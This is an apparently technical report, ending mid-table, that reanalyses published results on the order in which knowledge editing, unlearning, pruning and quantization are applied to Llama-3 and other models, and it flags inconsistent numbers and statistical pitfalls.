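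The MMLU scores form three groups: 0.52 for GD alone, 0.58 to 0.59 after light pruning or editing, and 0.32 to 0.36 after quantization to 4 or more bits. Kolbeinsson and colleagues probably used at least two different GD models. They report two retain weights, 40 and 400, which could reflect this, but the published tables aren't enough to confirm it. Checksums of the input models' weights would show whether the models differed.

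If the quantized runs did start from a worse GD model, their scores overstate the harm from quantization. The GD model scores 0.32 after 4-bit GPTQ, 20 points below GD alone but only 3 points below the 8-bit version. The reverse order, GPTQ → GD, scores 0.56. The study reports the 24-point gap between the two orders as an order effect, but much of it may come from the starting model.

A no-change check works only if the step leaves the original model unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 8-bit round-to-nearest quantization lowers the original Books model's forget-set knowledge from 59.4 to 45.1 and the original News model's verbatim memory from 58.4 to 40.8. A tester with that setup needs a step that changes less, such as saving and reloading the model or pruning it at 0% sparsity. Both should leave the checksum of the weights unchanged, so any change in the scores must come from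 the test itself.

### An order effect at a single setting

Kolbeinsson and colleagues report an Order Sensitivity on edit success of 0.24 for MEMIT and Wanda. Order Sensitivity is the absolute difference in a score between the two orders of applying the methods. They use this figure to argue that MMLU misses important interactions, since the two orders have almost the same MMLU score. They also cite it as an example of a statistically reliable result, but the figure comes from 25% sparsity, and the effect nearly disappears at the next sparsity setting.

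| Sparsity | MEMIT → Wanda | Wanda → MEMIT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 35% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| 45% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 55% | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The 0.70 is odd because removing more weights should damage edits more, but here edit success rises by 15 points when sparsity goes from 25% to 35%. When Wanda follows LoRA instead, the scores fall steadily from 0.87 to 0.64, 0.37 and 0.18. MEMIT followed by SparseGPT at 25% scores 0.87. If MEMIT followed by Wanda had scored about the same, the order effect would be around 0.08.

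Other runs also cast doubt on the 0.70. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 8B, MEMIT → Wanda scores 0.94 and the reverse order 0.99. The Order Sensitivity of this pair is 0.00 on Mistral and 0.01 on Yi. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran MEMIT → Wanda → RMU on the base model, edit success was 99.5%. RMU trains the model to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, so it can hardly have restored almost 30 points of lost factual edits. That run must have started from a better MEMIT → Wanda model than the one that scored 0.70.

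The reported standard error of the 0.24 is only 0.03. It measures how much the results vary between ten batches of facts, so it can be small even if all ten share a mistake. A wrong setting, a poor calibration sample or a faulty copy of the statistics that MEMIT uses would lower the results for every batch.

The size of the standard error also suggests a shared cause. If eight batches had scored a normal 0.88 and two had failed completely, the average would be 0.70, as reported, but the standard error would be about 0.12. The reported error of 0.03 means that the batches gave similar results, assuming it was calculated with the ordinary formula.

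A tester who finds such a value should repeat the sequence from the original model with a new calibration sample, and add neighboring settings such as 20% and 30% sparsity. A real effect should change gradually across these settings. The order effect between GPTQ and fine-tuning is more consistent across settings: editing first gives higher edit success at both 4 bits (0.79 against 0.44) and 3 bits (0.27 against 0.10).

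### One method, two sets of scores

Zhang and colleagues report scores for the same unlearning methods on Books twice, once in their main results and once as baselines for SURE. The two sets of scores agree for GA_GDR. For the other three methods with a retain loss, the 4-bit scores are identical but the full-precision scores differ.

| Method | Verbatim, main results | Verbatim, SURE baseline | Verbatim, 4-bit (both) | Knowledge, main results | Knowledge, SURE baseline | Knowledge, 4-bit (both) |
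|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA_GDR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 33.7 |
| GA_KLR | 13.0 | 23.8 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 25.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO_GDR | 0.4 | 3.2 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 27.4 | 31.9 |
| NPO_KLR | 12.4 | 22.6 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 22.7 | 34.2 |

The appendix doesn't explain the difference and states that the baselines for SURE use the same setup as the main results. On News, the full-precision scores match in both places, so the problem is limited to Books.

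Two slightly different unlearned models might round to nearly the same 4-bit weights, as Zhang and colleagues' theory predicts, but three pairs of models are unlikely to match to one decimal place on every measure. The researchers more likely retrained or retested the full-precision models and reused the 4-bit scores.

The 8-bit GA_KLR model probably came from the model in the main results. It scores 12.4 on verbatim memory and 35.1 on the retain set, close to the full-precision scores in the main results (13.0 and 33.7) and far from those in the SURE comparison (23.8 and 51.9). The 4-bit model could have come from either full-precision model.

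The main finding holds in both versions, because verbatim memory for GA_KLR jumps to 75.6 from either starting point. The recovery of knowledge is less robust, shrinking from 18.5 points to 4.5 for NPO_GDR and from 19.5 to 9.5 for GA_KLR. The rise in utility after quantization, which helped show that rounding had undone the unlearning, also depends on the version. GA_KLR's retain-set score rises from 33.7 to 51.3 in one but falls slightly, from 51.9 to 51.3, in the other. Anyone citing the Books results should give both sets of numbers or rely on News instead.

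### Seeds and hardware

The result of a single run depends partly on chance. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't show how much it would vary with other seeds. A composition has several sources of randomness. The tester draws a batch of facts and a calibration sample, training shuffles the forget set, LoRA starts from random values, and RMU uses a random direction. With a separate seed for each, a tester can vary one at a time and see which affect the result.

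Kolbeinsson and colleagues describe their compression methods as deterministic. This holds for a fixed calibration sample, but another sample could lead Wanda to remove different weights. They also report that accuracy scores varied little across repeated unlearning runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

Their tables show much larger variation for GA. Llama-3 8B has the same scores after 8-bit GPTQ as after 8-bit AWQ, but when GA follows, the GPTQ model scores 0.45 on WMDP and 0.50 on MMLU, while the AWQ model scores 0.28 and 0.37. When GA follows AWQ at 4, 5, 6 and 8 bits, the WMDP scores are 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.28, compared with 0.46 when GA is applied to the uncompressed model. GA's loss has no minimum where training would settle, so tiny differences between starting models may grow. AWQ also rescales some weights, which could change the effect of a given learning rate.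 Repeating GA from identical weights would not reveal either problem.

Even a finished model with random sampling turned off can give different answers on different machines. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. The bfloat16 number format, for example, has no values between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has the same result. Adding the two 1s together first makes the total 258. The order depends partly on how many questions the graphics card processes together. If two words are almost tied as the most likely next word, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

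*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures this across 12 combinations of card type, number of cards and batch size, with the same seed and no random sampling. In bfloat16, accuracy varied modestly on a set of mathematics problems and on easy programming tasks, but substantially more on medium and hard programming tasks. Using 32-bit numbers greatly reduced the divergence. Harder tasks usually need longer answers, which give more chances for a near tie, so short factual answers and four-choice questions should vary less than the long answers in a fluency test.

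*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that a model's outputs also diverge when it runs at different precisions, which matters for anyone who needs to replay a run exactly or keep an audit trail. The proposed remedy adds less than 4% to response time on one type of card with small batches. It reduces the divergence but doesn't guarantee identical outputs, so a no-change check should compare scores and count changed answers rather than require the text to match word for word.

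The simplest precaution when comparing compositions is to test every model on the same type and number of GPUs, with the same batch size. Testing one saved model several times under different conditions then shows how much variation the hardware adds. If that variation is close in size to the effect being measured, the tester can repeat the final comparison with 32-bit arithmetic. The weights should keep their quantized values so that the extra precision doesn't undo the compression.

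### How many repeats a 0.05 effect needs

The number of repeats depends on σ, the standard deviation between complete runs of the same composition. To detect a true difference δ between two orders, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each order needs about

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs. The table gives the numbers for δ = 0.05, rounded up and adjusted for the difficulty of estimating σ from a few runs.

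| Standard deviation between runs | Runs of each order |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 4 |
| 0.03 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 17 |

The no-change results give a rough σ for MEMIT. Edit success is 0.89 with MEMIT alone, 0.94 when either 8-bit quantizer follows it, 0.95 when 8-bit GPTQ comes first and 0.98 when 8-bit AWQ comes first. These five values should be nearly equal, and their standard deviation is about 0.03. With that σ, each order needs seven runs. Each published value is an average over ten batches, so comparing the two orders in full would take 140 edited models.

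Using the same facts in both orders reduces the number of batches needed, because an unusually hard batch then lowers both scores. If Kolbeinsson and colleagues paired their batches this way, about six would be enough to detect a 0.05 order effect between MEMIT and AWQ, and about thirty between MEMIT and GPTQ, based on their standard errors. Extra batches can't expose a mistake they all share, like the one suspected behind the 0.24, so it is better to spread the batches over several complete runs, each with its own calibration sample.

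Noise also inflates Order Sensitivity, because an absolute difference can't be negative. Two orders with the same true score will have an average Order Sensitivity of about 1.13σ, or 0.03 for MEMIT. The published values for MEMIT with SparseGPT, AWQ and GPTQ are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.03, so they aren't evidence that order matters for those pairs. Reporting the signed difference with its uncertainty avoids this bias.

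### Many comparisons at once

The 282 combinations of two interventions make up 141 pairs, each tested in both orders. Even if order never mattered, a 5% significance threshold would flag about seven of the 141 pairs on any one score. Dividing the threshold by 141 keeps the risk of any false alarm across the pairs at about 5%, but each comparison then needs about two and a half times as many runs to detect the same effect.

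Testing in two stages takes less compute than running every pair many times. The tester first runs every pair a few times, then repeats only the pairs that showed large differences, using new seeds. The tester estimates the size of the effect from the new runs alone, because the largest of many noisy differences is usually an overestimate.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues summarize their comparisons by counting how often each method beats the others. A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.30, and standard errors aren't taken into account. When combined with editing, SparseGPT beats Wanda by eight wins to six, with ten ties. Tossing a fair coin 14 times would give a split at least that uneven 79% of the time, so the result doesn't favor either method. AWQ beats GPTQ by 17 to 2, which would almost never happen by chance if the comparisons were independent. They aren't fully independent, because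 edit success and generalization are measured on the same edited models, but a lead that large is still hard to dismiss.

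## What tests of pairs have found

Whether two interventions interfere depends at least as much on the specific methods used as on the types of intervention. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that in Llama-3 8B, RMU has little effect on factual edits, while GD, which unlearns the same material, removes about half of them or more. Edits made by fine-tuning score 0.70 after 3-bit AWQ quantization but only 0.27 after 3-bit GPTQ. The version published at ICLR 2025 reports 417 compositions.

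### Editing and compression

Pruning an edited model removes the edits faster than it damages the model. Fine-tuned edits score 0.96 when SparseGPT removes 25% of the weights, 0.64 at 45% and 0.33 at 55%. MMLU falls more slowly over the same range, from 0.60 to 0.53 and then 0.44. When the model is pruned before editing, fine-tuned edits still score 0.95 with 55% of the weights removed.

The table shows edit success in both orders.

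| Compression | Fine-tuning, edit first | Fine-tuning, compress first | MEMIT, edit first | MEMIT, compress first | LoRA, edit first | LoRA, compress first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, 25% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| SparseGPT, 55% | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Wanda, 55% | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
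| GPTQ, 3-bit | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

Pruning first probably helps because fine-tuning then adjusts the weights that remain. If the edit comes first, it is spread over many weights, and pruning removes some of them without regard to the edit. MEMIT gains much less from pruning first. Its formula relies on statistics about the inputs each layer usually receives, and these may not fit the pruned model if they came from the unpruned one. The study tests neither explanation.

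The edits score 0.95, but only 0.66 on rephrased questions, and pruning 55% of the model's weights had already lowered its MMLU score by 18 points. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a pruned model new answers without undoing the damage from pruning.

An edit that seems lost after pruning may still be in the model. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) distinguishes between pruning that erases an answer and pruning that only demotes it below another one. When asked when the Azores were discovered, an unpruned model answered "Around 1427", and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The second answer counts as wrong, though it is only less precise, since 1427 is in the 15th century. The first token of the original answer still ranked third in the pruned model, which also chose the right option from a list. Edit success is measured on the answer a model writes, so a multiple-choice version of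 the same questions could show how many edits pruning has only demoted.

With quantization, the better order depends on the quantizer. With GPTQ, editing first is better for all three editors, although the difference for MEMIT at 4 bits is within the noise. With AWQ, compressing first is better, except for MEMIT at 4 bits, where the orders tie. In his talk about the study, O'Brien recommended compressing first when quantizing below 8 bits, which fits the AWQ results but not the GPTQ ones.

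Rounding a fine-tuned model to 3 bits with AWQ lowers edit success from 0.99 to 0.70. Edit success is 1.00 when AWQ comes before fine-tuning, which is puzzling if the code recompressed the model after editing, because those edits would have been rounded to 3 bits too. AWQ's new scaling may happen to preserve the edits, or the code may have skipped the second rounding. If it did, the 1.00 belongs to a model that is no longer fully 3-bit. Anyone planning to apply AWQ before editing should check the size of the final file.

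A model can also lose fluency even when edits succeed. When LoRA edits are applied to a model already quantized to 3 bits with AWQ, edit success is 1.00, but WikiText perplexity rises from 7.5 to 55.4. Editing first and then quantizing gives a perplexity of 24.3.

*CACHE-UK* (2026) reports much worse results for editing quantized models. It tests repeated updates to 4-bit models for use in finance, and measures generalization rather than success on the original question. Existing editors score 12% to 22%, and the paper's new method scores 28%. The paper compares these scores with the 70% to 90% originally reported for ROME and MEMIT at full precision and attributes the gap to quantization, though it acknowledges that the models, data and tests all differ. It does not test the same sequence of updates on a full-precision model, so the repeated editing could be just as responsible. When Kolbeinsson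 and colleagues used MEMIT to add a single batch of 50 facts to a 4-bit AWQ model, generalization was 0.89.

None of their pairs combines two compression methods. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) reports tests of such pairs on Llama-2 7B and 13B and Llama-3 8B. It finds that the stronger compression should come later, so light pruning should come before heavy quantization. The result holds on Llama-3 8B for three pruning methods and four quantizers, but the tests measure general performance rather than edits or unlearning.

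### Unlearning and compression

When RMU is used for unlearning and Wanda for pruning to 25% sparsity, the model's WMDP score is 28.5% if unlearning comes first and 31.9% if pruning comes first. The difference is small, but it exceeds the half-point variation that Kolbeinsson and colleagues report between repeated runs, and it grows as Wanda removes more weights.

| Sparsity | Wanda only | Wanda → RMU | RMU → Wanda | SparseGPT only | SparseGPT → RMU | RMU → SparseGPT |
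|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 35% | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 45% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 55% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

RMU lowers the original model's WMDP score by 29 points and its MMLU score by 5. When the model has been pruned with Wanda to 45% sparsity, RMU lowers WMDP by 11 points and leaves MMLU unchanged. At 55% sparsity, RMU no longer lowers WMDP, which stays at 0.36, but it still reduces utility, with MMLU falling from 0.37 to 0.32.

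O'Brien suggested that a compressed model may store its knowledge more densely, making it harder to modify, but added that nobody had proven or rigorously studied this. The SparseGPT results count against it as a general explanation. At 45% sparsity, the models pruned with SparseGPT and Wanda have almost the same WMDP and MMLU scores before unlearning, yet RMU lowers the WMDP score to 0.31 for the SparseGPT model and only to 0.39 for the Wanda model.

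The effect of quantization also depends on the method. After 4-bit GPTQ, RMU lowers the WMDP score only to 0.45, compared with 0.27 when RMU is applied first. After 4-bit AWQ, RMU lowers it to 0.27, slightly better than the 0.29 when RMU is applied first. This difference suggests that storing knowledge in fewer bits does not by itself make it harder to remove.

The unlearning settings, which Kolbeinsson and colleagues chose on the uncompressed model, may explain more. Unlike Wanda, SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's outputs close to the original, so the settings may suit a SparseGPT model better. The second round of compression could also have erased some of the unlearning, especially with GPTQ. Nobody has tested these explanations on the models in the study. Measuring activations before RMU, and WMDP scores before and after recompression, would be an easy first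 step.

Unlearning before compression is the safer order for RMU in these tests, but not for every method. When Wanda prunes a GD model, the WMDP score rises from 0.26 to 0.35 at 25% sparsity, 0.38 at 35% and 0.46 at 45%. The score at 45% is only 0.04 below that of a model pruned by Wanda to the same sparsity without unlearning, so pruning has restored most of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. SparseGPT leaves the GD model's score at 0.27 or 0.28 at the same three sparsity levels.

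Later work still finds that quantization, too, can restore unlearned knowledge. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, report that models unlearned with gradient-based methods regain up to 0.05 in accuracy after quantization. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that quantization weakens forgetting more than it reduces utility.

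### Editing and unlearning

Edits and RMU work together in either order, whichever editor Kolbeinsson and colleagues used. With GD, the edits survive only if they come last.

| Pair | Edit success, edit first | Edit success, unlearn first | WMDP, edit first | WMDP, unlearn first | MMLU, edit first | MMLU, unlearn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and RMU | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
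| MEMIT and RMU | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| LoRA and RMU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning and GD | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| MEMIT and GD | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| LoRA and GD | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The order of editing and unlearning changes edit success by at most 0.01 with RMU and by 0.40 to 0.67 with GD. Some of GD's effect is general damage, since MMLU also drops to 0.36–0.45 when GD comes last. The study may have used more than one GD model, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain, but the drop is large for all three editors.

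LoRA editing after GD (last row) raises WMDP to 0.54, close to the original model's 0.58, which is more worrying. The edits are 50 ordinary facts unrelated to biology or cybersecurity, so they can't have taught the model the answers. The GD → LoRA score contradicts Kolbeinsson and colleagues' own conclusion that, GA aside, editing doesn't disrupt forgetting. GD's unlearning does survive fine-tuning and MEMIT, and RMU's survives LoRA. A developer who unlearns with GD and later updates facts with LoRA could undo the unlearning without noticing, because edit success is perfect and the MMLU score looks normal.

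Gradient ascent (GA) does badly in both orders. It reduces edit success to zero when applied after editing, and it still leaves WMDP accuracy between 0.34 and 0.47 when applied before editing.

### Does it matter which layers change?

RMU normally changes layer 3 and MEMIT layers 4 to 8, so they might be compatible only because they change different layers. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues made both methods change the same layers, the scores for the better order changed little. Edit success went from 0.97 to 0.98, WMDP from 0.29 to 0.27, and MMLU from 0.56 to 0.54. The difference between the two orders shrank from 0.01 to zero on edit success and from 0.04 to 0.01 on generalization. Kolbeinsson and colleagues describe a slight increase in Order Sensitivity when the layers overlap, but their table shows no increase on any score.

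Separate layers are therefore not necessary for this pair to work, nor are they sufficient. GD trains only the last 16 of the model's 32 layers, well away from the layers that MEMIT edits, but still destroys almost half of the edits.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that RMU and MEMIT are compatible because both are precise. This is plausible because two changes to the same matrix can affect the outputs for different inputs. MEMIT's formula is designed to leave the outputs for existing inputs almost unchanged, and RMU's retain loss limits changes to how the model processes ordinary text. But the experiment varies the layers and not the precision, so it rules out the choice of layers as the explanation without confirming that precision is the cause. It also covers only one pair of methods on one model. A direct test would keep the layers fixed and make the edits gradually less precise,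 or move the edited facts closer to the unlearned subject.

### When edits and unlearning concern the same facts

The edited facts in the study come from zsRE and the unlearned topics from WMDP, so the two rarely overlap. In practice they might, for example if a developer removes dangerous virology knowledge and also needs to correct the name of a vaccine's manufacturer. RMU scrambles activations for biology text in general, so it might well damage that edit even though it does not damage edits about sport.

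Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts*, studied overlap by training a model on both goals at once. Their editing loss *L*ₑ falls as new answers become more likely, and their unlearning loss *L*ᵤ falls as old answers become less likely. If the two datasets were identical, the gradients would be exact opposites, and every step toward one goal would be a step away from the other. Their theorem extends this to datasets that are merely similar. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the datasets, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no question–answer pair in common, and let *C* limit the size of the gradient from any one example. Then

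$$\lVert \nabla L_e + \nabla L_u \rVert \le 2Cd .$$

If 2*Cd* is no larger than the bigger of the two gradients, say ∇*L*ₑ, squaring both sides gives

$$2\,\nabla L_e \cdot \nabla L_u + \lVert \nabla L_u \rVert^2 \le 0 ,$$

so the gradients point in conflicting directions.

The condition can hold only if *d* is at most one half, because an average gradient can't be larger than *C*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give the example of a list of new COVID-19 treatments and a list of false cures. The two lists cover the same subject but may share no question–answer pairs, in which case *d* is 1 and the theorem doesn't apply.

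Their experiment is better evidence for the practical case. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and compared the editing and unlearning gradients at every step of one pass through the data. The gradients conflicted in most steps, and more often when the edited and unlearned facts were more alike. They propose storing conflicting changes in separate memory modules that the model looks up. Because they trained for both goals together, the experiment doesn't show what happens when one is done after the other. Unlearning after editing could do more harm, because nothing in the unlearning loss protects the earlier edits unless the developer adds them to the retain set.

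The overlap between unlearning and editing can also be deliberate. *CoME* (2025) unlearns an outdated fact while adding its replacement, on the grounds that the model may otherwise keep both facts and confuse them. It unlearns and edits in a single step because a gap between the two operations could distort other knowledge.

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses editing methods to do the unlearning, replacing the original answer with a refusal such as "I don't know". It tests this on 40 facts that Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B had learned in pretraining. The scores in the table measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's response, so lower scores are better on the forget set and higher scores are better on the retain set. Before unlearning, Llama-2 scored 0.82 and Mistral 0.86.

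| Method | Llama-2, forget set | Llama-2, retain set | Mistral, forget set | Mistral, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | not reported | not reported |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.66 |

AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that restricts its changes to directions that should not affect other knowledge, clearly does best on Llama-2. WISE, which stores edits in a separate copy of some weights, also beats the unlearning methods there. Li, Wang and colleagues rate methods by subtracting the forget score from 1 and adding the retain score. On Mistral, the unlearning method GD scores 1.52 by this measure, ahead of AlphaEdit at 1.40 and WISE at 1.08, so the paper's claim that the two editors perform well in every setting is too strong.

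Editing methods also do less well on knowledge from fine-tuning. On invented business contracts that Llama-2 had been fine-tuned on, AlphaEdit scored 1.20 and DPO 1.68. Plain MEMIT severely damaged the model when it had to store many separate refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues solved this by joining five questions into one with a shared refusal. With 80 questions to forget, MEMIT then scored 1.63, level with AlphaEdit and slightly above GD.

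Li, Wang and colleagues compare editing and unlearning methods but never apply them in sequence. Using an editing method for both jobs could let a developer avoid a risky combination, but editing a model to refuse a question may not remove the knowledge behind the answer. On rephrased questions, AlphaEdit's forget score rose from 0.08 to 0.14 and WISE's from 0.28 to 0.46. The approach also needs a list of specific questions, so it suits a few dozen facts about a person better than all of hazardous biology.

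### How far the results carry over to other models

Kolbeinsson and colleagues repeated selected pairs on four more models. Unlearning before pruning still worked better on the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B, where applying RMU and then Wanda gave a WMDP score of 26.8%, compared with 31.8% for the reverse order. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the two orders differed by less than a point. The order of RMU and AWQ mattered slightly more on Mistral, where the difference was 0.04, than on Llama, where it was 0.02.

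MEMIT and RMU remain compatible on Mistral, where the order changes edit success by 0.03. On the instruction-tuned Llama, editing first is better by 4.5 points, while on the base model, unlearning first is better by about one point. The pair works in both orders on both models, but a small preference for one order on one model does not reliably predict which order will be better on another.

Results for editing combined with compression vary more between models. Switching the order of MEMIT and AWQ changes edit success by 0.01 on Llama and Yi and by 0.11 on Mistral. The large MEMIT–Wanda effect on the base Llama model, which is doubtful in any case, doesn't appear on Mistral or Yi.

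Results on the small Llama-3.2 1B are mixed. Pruning with Wanda before fine-tuning raises edit success from 0.90 to 1.00 but lowers generalization from 0.75 to 0.65. Kolbeinsson and colleagues write that the preference for compressing first is stronger in the 8B model. This is true for LoRA, where the gap is 8 points in the 8B model and 2 in the 1B, but for fine-tuning the gap in edit success is 3 points in the 8B model and 10 in the 1B. All five models came out in 2023 or 2024 and have at most 9 billion weights. Kolbeinsson and colleagues say it is unknown whether the results hold at larger scales.

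### Other pairs of interventions

A developer may also fine-tune an edited model for a new task. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) compares facts added with ROME to facts the model already knew. The model gave the added facts a probability above 99% and the known ones about 60%, yet the known ones survived fine-tuning better. In one example, ROME raised the probability of "Apple" to 99.2% in a model that had preferred "Microsoft" at 25.8%. A high probability right after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit will last.

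Fine-tuning affects individual edits in different ways that an average success rate doesn't show. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes cases in which answers made of common words, such as "English" or "piano", tended to survive, while rare ones such as "Lecanorales", a group of lichens, tended to disappear. Losing an edit doesn't always restore the old answer. One model edited from "Paris" to "Philadelphia" said "London" after fine-tuning. A few failed edits began to work after fine-tuning.

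*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained first to be safe and then to be helpful kept their safety gains. Most earlier studies found that further training weakens safety, sometimes even when the new data is harmless. The paper suggests that safety and helpfulness may overlap more in agents' tasks than in chat, so the result may not apply to ordinary chat models.

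*OrthAlign* (2025) trained models for harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders, using a method designed to keep the two from interfering. The average score was 79.6% with helpfulness last and 77.3% with harmlessness last, and the paper concludes that the method is robust to order. But each goal scored higher when the model trained on it last. Helpfulness was 71.1% when it came last and 61.9% when it came first, and harmlessness was 92.7% when last and 88.1% when first. These differences partly cancel in the average, which differs by only 2.3 points between the two orders.

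A steering vector is a fixed vector that a developer adds to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) tested vectors for sycophancy, short-sighted choices and conciseness on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On average, all three made attacks on the model's safeguards more successful, even the one meant only to shorten its answers. A correction to the vectors reduced this side effect while keeping the intended effect.

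## Applying all three: choosing an order and judging the result

A developer who prunes, unlearns and edits the same model can do so in six orders. Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran all six on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3 8B, using Wanda to prune to 25% sparsity, RMU to unlearn and MEMIT to edit. The table gives the resulting models' scores in percent. Higher is better for every score except WMDP, where lower is better.

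| Order | Base: MMLU | Base: WMDP | Base: edit success | Base: generalization | Instruct: MMLU | Instruct: WMDP | Instruct: edit success | Instruct: generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda → RMU → MEMIT | 56.36 | 30.77 | 99.20 | 93.70 | 57.57 | 31.46 | 86.72 | 83.50 |
| Wanda → MEMIT → RMU | 55.23 | 31.30 | 95.86 | 90.26 | 59.09 | 34.68 | 99.10 | 84.77 |
| MEMIT → Wanda → RMU | 54.63 | 27.60 | 99.50 | 90.30 | 54.27 | 26.98 | 94.60 | 85.27 |
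| MEMIT → RMU → Wanda | 54.17 | 28.00 | 99.50 | 90.12 | 54.61 | 27.39 | 91.53 | 80.47 |
| RMU → Wanda → MEMIT | 53.87 | 28.20 | 93.00 | 92.00 | 53.77 | 26.41 | 86.00 | 80.77 |
| RMU → MEMIT → Wanda | 54.32 | 28.20 | 94.67 | 85.17 | 54.53 | 26.33 | 74.82 | 81.44 |

Changing the order shifts the MMLU score by at most 2.49 points on the base model and 5.32 on the instruction-tuned one. Edit success varies more, by 6.50 and 24.28 points. Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that general ability stays stable while the success of individual interventions depends on the order.

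Both ends of the 24.28-point range are doubtful. The highest score, 99.10, comes from Wanda → MEMIT → RMU, and both edit scores in that row match those reported for Wanda → MEMIT without RMU. RMU changes the model, so an exact match to two decimal places on both scores is unlikely. Kolbeinsson and colleagues may have copied the numbers or measured the edits before the last step. The lowest score, 74.82, is the only one of the twelve that is lower than its generalization score. Compared with RMU → MEMIT, pruning seems to have lowered the score by 14.6 points on the original questions but only 3 on the rephrased ones, which is hard to explain. Without these two values, the range is 8.60 points, not much wider than on the base model.

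### Conflicting advice on the order

Based on these results, Kolbeinsson and colleagues advise compressing early, unlearning next and editing last. Elsewhere in the same paper they contradict this by advising unlearning before compression, and they repeat that advice for RMU and Wanda on both versions of the model.

The scores for the three-step runs support the pairwise advice, at least for unlearning. WMDP is between 30.8% and 34.7% in the four runs that start with Wanda and between 26.3% and 28.2% in the other eight. Pruning first gives the highest MMLU on both models, but probably in part because RMU, which lowers both scores, had less effect. One way to weigh the two scores is the unlearning score from Che and colleagues, which ranks models that start from the same original by MMLU minus WMDP. By that measure, the two orders that start with Wanda come last on both models, although on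 the base model Wanda → RMU → MEMIT is less than 0.1 points behind fourth place.

Average edit success is also lower when MEMIT comes last than when it comes first, at 96.1% versus 99.5% on the base model and 86.4% versus 93.1% on the instruction-tuned model. Editing last does better only on generalization on the base model, by 2.6 points.

MEMIT → Wanda → RMU looks like the best compromise, but its scores don't fit the results for pairs. When RMU follows Wanda without any editing, WMDP is about 31.8% on both models. Adding MEMIT first lowers it to 27.6% and 27.0%, though fifty factual edits should not make a pruned model easier to unlearn. The edit success of 99.5% is also hard to reconcile with the 70% for MEMIT → Wanda. On the base model, all four scores are within half a point of those for MEMIT → RMU → Wanda. This could be a real interaction, or the program may have run the steps in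 a different order from the one in the table. Anyone who wants to use this order should rerun it first and log every operation.

Wanda at 25% sparsity is mild compression, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not test a quantizer in three-step runs. The advice to compress early is a poor starting point for 4-bit GPTQ, since RMU and two of the three editors worked better when applied before GPTQ in the pairwise tests.

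### Choosing an order with fixed limits

A developer can defend almost any of the six orders by choosing which score to emphasize. Setting limits in advance prevents this. The developer could require, say, a WMDP score of at most 30% and edit success of at least 90%, then choose the order with the highest MMLU score among those that meet both limits.

| Order | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
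| Wanda → RMU → MEMIT | Fails on WMDP | Fails on WMDP and edit success |
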